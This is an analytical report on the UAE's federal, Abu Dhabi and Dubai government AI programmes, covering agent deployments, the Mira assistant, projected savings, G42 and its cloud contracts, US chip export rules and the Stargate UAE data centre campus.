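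Two days later Sheikh Hamdan, Dubai's Crown Prince, attended the announcement of FedAI's first 17 partners. Al Bayan's *حمدان بن محمد* (2026) lists them: G42, Inception42, Presight, Core42, Etisalat, du, Moro Hub, Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud, Oracle, IBM, Cohere, SAAL, Open Innovation, Arabic.AI and EDC. The first four belong to the G42 group, and Moro Hub belongs to Dubai's state utility. The list does not include OpenAI, Abu Dhabi's partner for checking food imports, but Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI may be included in a later group of partners. Ata's *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the government enlisted nine technology companies on the same day to help with the training.

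The arrangements for auditing agents are much less clear. FedAI has approved suppliers and controlled access, the Cabinet has added a section on AI procurement to federal financial policies, and the April plan promised continuous assessment of performance. These controls mostly govern what a ministry may buy and connect. Al Bayan's account of the platform does not name anyone who would test an agent before release, review a sample of its decisions or shut it down. The gateway could in principle record what each agent did, which an auditor would need, but officials have not promised that it will. An outside auditor would be especially useful because the ministers responsible for the agents are under pressure to adopt them quickly.

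The first project residents will notice is Mira, a personal assistant that the government unveiled on 23 November 2026. Its rollout will start in March 2027 with residency, identity documents, passport renewals, education and healthcare, according to Saseendran's *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027* (2026). The government aims to offer all UAE government services through Mira by the end of 2027. Users will explain what they need in their own language, and Mira will identify the responsible entity, gather information the government already holds and prepare the documents. A week after the unveiling, officials held a workshop in Dubai to get government entities ready, according to Emirates 24|7's *UAE's AI-powered government assistant 'Mira'* (2026).

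### Dubai's programme

Digital Dubai is roughly Dubai's counterpart to DGE. The emirate formed it in 2021 from its smart-city, data, statistics and cybersecurity bodies. Sheikh Hamdan launched Dubai's earlier AI plan, the Dubai Universal Blueprint for AI, in April 2024 and soon afterwards appointed 22 chief AI officers in government entities. In October 2026 Dubai began an agentic AI accelerator across 33 entities.

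On 18 November 2026 Sheikh Hamdan approved the City AI Agent initiative. Its AI agents will identify what a resident needs and coordinate the procedures across Dubai's government entities, so that the resident deals with one service. He also launched 93 agents for human resources, finance and procurement, which work inside a Government Resource Planning (GRP) system that Dubai's entities share.

Here Dubai seems to be ahead of Abu Dhabi, where a single ERP system is still a target for 2027. Abu Dhabi has the larger app, with more than 1,200 services on TAMM compared with 380 on DubaiNow, Dubai's equivalent, according to Bin Bishr's *Mira is a milestone* (2026). The counts are not fully comparable, because TAMM also handles business services such as trade licences. Digital Dubai plans to add more than 180 services to DubaiNow by the end of February 2027, according to Gulf News' *More than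 180 new services are set to be added to 'DubaiNow'*. Mira's rollout begins just after that.

Dubai also gives more attention to private business. A separate programme aims to deliver 100 specialised assistants in two years, support 50 new agentic AI companies and help 295,000 companies adopt agentic AI, according to Gulf News' *Sheikh Hamdan approves new digital economy initiatives* (2026).

### Checking Dubai's projected savings

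Dubai expects the 93 agents to carry out more than 34 million tasks a year, save over 812,000 working hours and cut costs by more than AED 151 million across 85 entities. Saseendran (2026) reports these projections in *Dubai launches "City AI Agent" to understand residents' needs and revolutionise services*. They are detailed enough to test for plausibility.

The hours saved come to about 8,700 per agent, which is the working time of nearly five full-time employees at roughly 1,850 hours a year each. The total saving equals the working time of about 440 employees, or five per entity, which is believable for routine office work.

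The saving per task is about 86 seconds, so the total is sensitive to how much checking the agents need. If employees spent 20 seconds reviewing each task, the reviews would take about 189,000 hours, nearly a quarter of the projected saving.

Dividing the money by the hours gives AED 186 per hour, or about AED 29,000 a month for a full-time employee. That seems high for clerical work. Dubai may have included senior staff, pensions and office costs, or savings unrelated to working time, such as better prices from suppliers.

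To confirm the figures, Dubai would have to time the same tasks before and after introducing the agents, including the time staff spend checking and correcting the agents' work. Introducing the agents in some of the 85 entities a few months before the others would give a fair comparison. Dubai would also have to subtract the cost of the software and computing. The AED 151 million would be a cash saving only if spending on salaries, overtime or contractors fell. If staff stay on the payroll and do other work, the government gains their time, which may be just as valuable but doesn't reduce the budget.

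### Rivalry or coordination

| | Abu Dhabi | Federal government | Dubai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | DGE | Taskforce under the Minister of Cabinet Affairs | Digital Dubai |
| Main goal | AI-native government, with 200+ AI solutions | Agentic AI in 50% of operations, services and procedures | One AI service across government entities |
| Date | 2027 | About April 2028 | Approved November 2026 |
| For residents | TAMM | Mira, from March 2027 | DubaiNow; City AI Agent planned |
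| For officials | One ERP system planned | FedAI | GRP with 93 agents |

The projects have separate apps, deadlines and leaders, and some make competing claims to be first. Abu Dhabi wants to be the world's first AI-native government, while Sheikh Mohammed said the federal government would be the first in the world to deploy agentic AI widely. Saseendran's report on the City AI Agent also uses Abu Dhabi's phrase, describing the agent as a step towards "an AI-native government". In November 2026, Abu Dhabi made a major announcement on the 2nd, Dubai on the 18th and the federal government on the 23rd.

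The rivalry between these governments is an inference. Officials do not describe one another as competitors, and the dates may partly reflect the autumn conference season. Still, each government has a reason to want the credit, and a shared programme would have little need for three claims to be first. Some of the competition is probably useful, because residents who find one app easier to use will wonder why the other is harder.

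UAE Pass is the best evidence of coordination. The federal telecoms regulator developed this digital identity with Dubai's and Abu Dhabi's digital authorities, and residents use the same login for TAMM, DubaiNow and federal services. They can also use it to sign documents and share verified copies. It proves who someone is, but it does not by itself let one government see another's records or complete a transaction in the other's systems.

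Leaders with posts at both levels make cooperation easier. Sheikh Hamdan approved Dubai's City AI Agent and, nine days later, attended the federal FedAI announcement. Sheikh Mansour belongs to Abu Dhabi's ruling family and oversees the federal project. DGE's chairman, Ahmed Tamim Al Kuttab, provides a weaker link. The Cabinet appointed him to the board of the federal Emirates Development Bank at the same meeting that launched the 50 per cent project, but that post has no obvious connection with AI.

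In April 2026 the Cabinet also approved a data-sharing policy under which government collects a person's data once and reuses it securely. Dubai Media Office says it covers federal and local entities and the private sector. The policy documents an intention to share data, but it may not bind Abu Dhabi's departments because it is a Cabinet policy, not a federal law. An agreement between DGE and the federal government on which records to exchange, and for what purpose, would be stronger evidence of coordination.

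### Whether Mira will include TAMM

The promise of "all UAE government services" by the end of 2027 probably refers only to federal services, though it could mean every public service in the country. The Cabinet ordered only federal entities to connect to Mira, and officials often use "UAE Government" to mean the federal government.

Mira will duplicate the federal services in TAMM, and an Abu Dhabi resident may soon be able to start the same application in either.

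A family moving from Dubai to Abu Dhabi would have to deal with three governments. Mira could update their identity records, which are federal, but they would register the new tenancy through Abu Dhabi's systems and close the old electricity account with Dubai's utility. Unless the governments connect their systems, the family would need three apps and would have to know which government handles each task, the problem Mira is supposed to solve.

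The governments could fix this without merging anything. Mira could pass the tenancy request to TAMM, which would handle it like any other request and return the result. DGE would probably have to approve the connection, and the two sides would have to agree on who is responsible for mistakes. If Mira sent the wrong address and TAMM registered it, the family would need one office that could correct both records.

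Abu Dhabi has reason to agree because its residents would benefit. But it also has reason to keep TAMM as the service people open first, because the platform would be harder to sell to other governments if Abu Dhabi's own residents reached it mainly through a federal assistant.

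## The companies, university and data centres behind the plan

TAMM, the food-import checks and the federal agents all run on computing power and AI models that governments buy from companies. Many of these companies belong to one Abu Dhabi group, G42, and most of the underlying technology is American. The government plan already relies on some of these suppliers but could probably do without others, including the country's largest data-centre project.

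### Who owns and runs them

G42 is a private company founded in 2018. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the President. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes him as controlling the company. Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign investors, and the American firm Silver Lake hold stakes. Microsoft invested about $1.5 billion in 2024 and joined the board, according to *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026). G42 does not publish a full list of shareholders, so outsiders cannot tell what percentage Sheikh Tahnoon controls.

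He also chairs MGX, an investment company that Abu Dhabi set up in March 2024 with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners. In January 2024 the Ruler created the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council (AIATC), which sets the emirate's policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment. Sheikh Tahnoon was its chairman in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), though some press reports in November 2025 named Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, as chairman. Peng Xiao, chief executive of G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI supplier, was among the council's first members and so had a say in the emirate's AI policy.

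| Body | What it does | Link to DGE's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Core42 (part of G42) | Cloud computing | Provides the sovereign cloud with Microsoft |
| Inception42 (part of G42) | AI products and consultancy | Agreement to bring OpenAI's models into government |
| Khazna (part of G42) | Data centres | Indirect; it is building Stargate UAE |
| MGX | Investment | No direct contract known |
| AIATC | Policy on AI research and investment | No known authority over DGE |
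| MBZUAI | University | Training partner |

DGE answers to the Executive Council under a law older than AIATC. DGE and AIATC seem to be linked mainly through purchasing. AIATC influences what Abu Dhabi builds, and DGE is one of the customers.

### The contracts DGE relies on

The plan's closest link to these companies is a multi-year contract for a sovereign cloud, which DGE signed with Microsoft and Core42 in March 2025. The contract is the basis for DGE's target of moving all government operations to that cloud. Microsoft's Azure service supplies the computing, and Core42 adds software that controls where data may go and who can read it.

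The partners said the cloud would handle more than 11 million digital interactions a day. TAMM's 17 million transactions a year average about 47,000 a day, less than half a per cent of that, so an "interaction" must be much smaller than a transaction, perhaps any exchange of data between two systems.

OpenAI is a newer direct supplier. The food-import pilot runs OpenAI's models on GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, in data centres inside the UAE, according to Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026). Abu Dhabi announced the pilot, which was already running, on 2 November 2026. The same day, OpenAI and Inception42 signed a five-year agreement covering government, business and education. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI will provide models and engineers, Inception42 will provide consultants, and together they will build products for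 large UAE organisations. The announcement included no price and no named government customer. It suggests who will compete for DGE's next contracts, but not that DGE has awarded any.

The other two agreements signed that day were with state companies and are not part of DGE's plan. Mubadala will use AI to analyse investments and assess risks. The oil company ADNOC will use OpenAI's platform for coordinating AI agents across its operations, according to MEED's *Adnoc signs major AI agreement with OpenAI and G42* (2026). Because of these agreements, a dispute with OpenAI could now affect the emirate's government, its oil company and one of its largest funds at once.

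### How sovereign the cloud is

Abu Dhabi can keep its data inside the country and has a good deal of legal control over that data, but it cannot force the United States to sell it more chips or OpenAI to keep offering a model.

G42 defines sovereignty mainly by whose law applies. Under its Digital Embassies scheme, it proposes agreements between governments so that a country's laws would govern its data even on servers abroad. By that definition, using American equipment in Abu Dhabi does not in itself undermine sovereignty.

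The UAE's federal data protection law of 2021 exempts government data and the public authorities that process personal data, so Abu Dhabi's own standards provide most of the rules for its government's use of data. A separate federal law forbids sending health records abroad, with some exceptions.

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid warrant can require US providers, including Microsoft, to hand over data they control, wherever the servers are. But if only Core42 or the Abu Dhabi government holds the encryption keys, Microsoft can hand over only encrypted data it can't read.

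### American chips and their conditions

The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips, and G42 has had to earn access in stages. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The approval depended on security and reporting conditions, and G42 said a compliance system it had built, the Regulated Technology Environment, would govern the chips. In the spring of 2026 the State Department acknowledged that the system was running and promised continued access "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

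A much more generous rule took effect on 10 July 2026. The text, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets these buyers receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a licence:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces
- G42 and Core42, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

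State-owned companies and government contractors do not qualify just because they are linked to the government. Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence or an individual approval, although American officials intend to look favourably on applications involving MGX. Restrictions on dangerous uses and barred users still apply to all of them.

The rule covers "government agencies of the UAE" but doesn't specify whether these include the departments of a single emirate, such as DGE. This hardly matters while DGE's suppliers have their own approvals, but it would matter more if DGE wanted to buy chips itself.

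The most important condition is the April date, by which G42 and Core42 must have become "U.S. companies" or apply again to keep their status. G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, which cites Bloomberg. Becoming American would secure the chips, but it would probably bring Core42 under the CLOUD Act as well. In that case, Core42 could no longer protect Abu Dhabi's data in the sovereign cloud from an American warrant by holding the encryption keys.

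TAMM would keep running if the approval lapsed, because chips already installed would keep working and the approvals for Microsoft and OpenAI have no end date. G42 would find it harder to add capacity, and it could not freely move chips to another firm, because the licence rules also cover transfers within the country. Washington's power over Abu Dhabi's government is therefore mostly the ability to slow the growth of its computing capacity. A wider embargo that also stopped software updates and access to models would do far more damage, but it would hurt American companies too.

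American officials gave military and commercial reasons for the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, and its promise to match its AI investment at home with investment in American AI infrastructure. According to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026), no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, has the same status. A later administration could withdraw that status, since it rests on an alliance.

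### Objections to G42

Most American objections concern China. Mattone reports that until 2024 G42 built data centres with equipment from Huawei, and its investment arm held about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. G42 then began removing the equipment and selling the shares. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported a more serious allegation from a 2022 American intelligence assessment, that G42 had passed technology to Huawei which China then used to improve air-to-air missiles. G42 called this false and defamatory. The Biden administration had considered putting the company on its trade blacklist, but did not.

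Outsiders cannot tell whether the missile allegation is true, because they have only a newspaper's account of a secret assessment and a denial. The remaining risk is that a Chinese firm could rent time on chips in Abu Dhabi through a company that hides its identity, without having to smuggle any out. The 2025 campus agreement included a commitment to stricter identity checks on customers for this reason, and G42 has since installed monitoring in its data centres to American specifications.

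American officials reply that they have an export control officer in the UAE and work with local authorities against diversion. But The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) reports that the agency's chief has called enforcement understaffed. In *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, Combs (2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary on the July rule inaccurate and argued that the rule would strengthen AI security.

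Senator Elizabeth Warren called the decision corrupt. Four days before Donald Trump's inauguration, entities linked to Sheikh Tahnoon had bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The White House has denied any conflict of interest. The timing does not prove an exchange of favours, and the UAE's military help is enough to explain the rule. Still, the purchase makes it hard to fully trust the US government's security judgement.

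The surveillance allegations affect residents more directly. In December 2019 the New York Times reported, citing American officials, that the UAE was using a popular messaging app, ToTok, to track users' conversations and movements. The Associated Press then found company records linking the app to G42. Peng Xiao had earlier run a subsidiary of DarkMatter, an Emirati security firm. Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence staff working at DarkMatter had helped the state hack dissidents and journalists.

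ToTok's makers denied spying, and the UAE's telecoms regulator responded that Emirati law bans unlawful interception. Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who analysed the app, found no malware or hidden back door. He found that ToTok collected only contacts, messages and locations that users had agreed to share. This is only partly reassuring, because an app like this can be useful to a security service without any hacking.

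Washington's conditions are meant to keep American chips away from China, so they do not address how the UAE government uses residents' data. The July rule gives that government, including its armed forces, licence-free access to the chips. A system that logs every user of a chip could fully satisfy American inspectors and still leave residents unable to find out how officials had used their medical records. Although there is no evidence here that G42 has misused data from TAMM or the sovereign cloud, this gap is a reason to want an outside auditor, particularly when the company's chairman is also the national security adviser.

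### Stargate UAE

The largest item in the country's AI programme is a planned 5-gigawatt (GW) data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Stargate UAE is its first 1 GW. Khazna is building it, and G42's partners in the project are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Reuters puts the cost at $30 billion. The other 4 GW had no announced tenants at the time of MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*, in which Al Kaissi described "deep discussions" with more American cloud companies.

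The first phase is 200 megawatts (MW), a fifth of Stargate UAE. Its date has slipped a little:

- In December 2025 Al Mubarak said that it would be ready in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). More than 5,000 workers were then on site.
- By June the expected date was before the end of the year, in TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026).
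- On 18 November the research group behind Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed it as under construction, with no power in use, and projected 200 MW for December.

Neither G42 nor OpenAI seems to have announced an opening by early December. Epoch AI's latest satellite image was a year old, so its figure of zero means only that it had not confirmed a working site. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt in about January 2028, at a cost of $37.9 billion.

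Chip supply also lagged behind construction. A GB300 processor needs roughly 2 kW, including its share of the server and network, so the 35,000 that Washington approved in 2025 would draw about 70 MW, a third of the first phase's capacity. The July rule removed that limit.

### Missiles and data centres

The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, put the whole design in doubt. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and the company's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video that showed a map of the site. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

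Six people told Reuters that officials were revising the 5 GW plan. Instead of one campus, they would probably build a network of data centres around the country, some underground, with air defences and blast-resistant concrete. Officials were also considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data. The first phase would go ahead with some extra protection. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviews the specifics, which does not contradict the report.

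Most of the country's mountains are in two other emirates, Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. So a project that began on Abu Dhabi's land could need land and permits from other rulers, and perhaps a larger federal role.

There is no public evidence that the strikes interrupted TAMM, and DGE's main cloud runs on Azure, not Amazon. But the attacks also show that a government that runs all its operations on servers in one small country can lose them within a week. Estonia prepares for this kind of emergency by keeping copies of critical databases in Luxembourg, under Estonian control. G42 already sells similar arrangements to other governments, and Abu Dhabi may need one as much as they do.

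### Whether the government needs this much power

Government services almost certainly do not need all the computing capacity of Stargate UAE's first phase. TAMM and the federal government's digital services together handle about 325 million transactions a year. If each transaction occupied a GB300 processor for a full minute, which is generous for checking a form, the total would keep about 620 processors busy around the clock and use little more than 1 MW. At ten minutes each, the transactions would use 12 MW, or 6 per cent of the first phase's capacity. Busy hours and AI office assistants would add to this, but would have to add a great deal to fill even the first buildings.

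An outside estimate supports this. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, compared 1 MW to the backbone of a mid-sized language model serving an entire country, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says the finished gigawatt site could connect every government agency and business in the UAE to the most advanced models. That may be true, but it doesn't show what agencies have asked for.

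The access rules suggest that the campus is meant for cloud companies rather than government departments. The two governments reserved it for American hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, and for approved cloud providers. The Commerce Department's announcement emphasised the billions of people within 3,200 kilometres of the campus, and Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the user of Stargate UAE. Government departments could still use the capacity as customers of those firms.

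Peng Xiao set out the commercial aim at a Dubai conference in October 2026, arguing that the UAE could become an exporter of intelligence instead of energy (Abigael, 2026, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*). This would still take a lot of energy at home, since the campus at full size could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

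The food-import pilot does not seem to have needed Stargate UAE. It was in production on GPUs in the UAE on 2 November, more than two weeks before Epoch AI listed Stargate as having no power in use. A long delay to the campus would hurt G42 and the emirate's hopes for growth much more than it would hurt TAMM.

### What MGX and MBZUAI contribute

MGX's main AI holdings are abroad. It has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and was one of the first funders of the American Stargate project. In 2025 it joined BlackRock, Microsoft and others in agreeing to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, for about $40 billion. These investments help the UAE get chips, because it promised to invest in American infrastructure as part of the deal. They do not appear to supply DGE with anything directly. A stake in OpenAI may give Abu Dhabi easier access to its executives, but OpenAI also sells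 to governments that own none of its shares.

MBZUAI, the AI university, which took its first students in 2021, has a clearer connection because DGE named it as a training partner in the digital strategy. DGE's headline figure for trained employees does not separate out those who studied there, so the size of the university's contribution is unknown.

MBZUAI's research has probably reached TAMM as well. The university helped to develop Jais, an open Arabic language model, with a G42 company and the American chipmaker Cerebras. When Microsoft and G42 described the technology behind TAMM in 2024, they listed OpenAI's models on Azure and a G42 platform that offered Jais among other models. This is evidence that Jais was available for TAMM, but it does not show how many residents' questions Jais answers, if any.

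The university's open models also partly address the worry about foreign control, because nobody can withdraw a model that DGE has already downloaded. But the models still rely on some foreign technology. The first version of K2 Think, a reasoning model that MBZUAI released with G42 in 2025, was built on an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A later version used the university's own base model. Both versions would normally run on American chips.

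Open models tend to be weaker than the best closed ones, but comparing a certificate of origin with a clause in a food regulation may not require the best model. If DGE checked OpenAI's model against past import decisions, it could run K2 Think on the same cases and compare their errors to see how much accuracy it would lose by not depending on OpenAI for that task.
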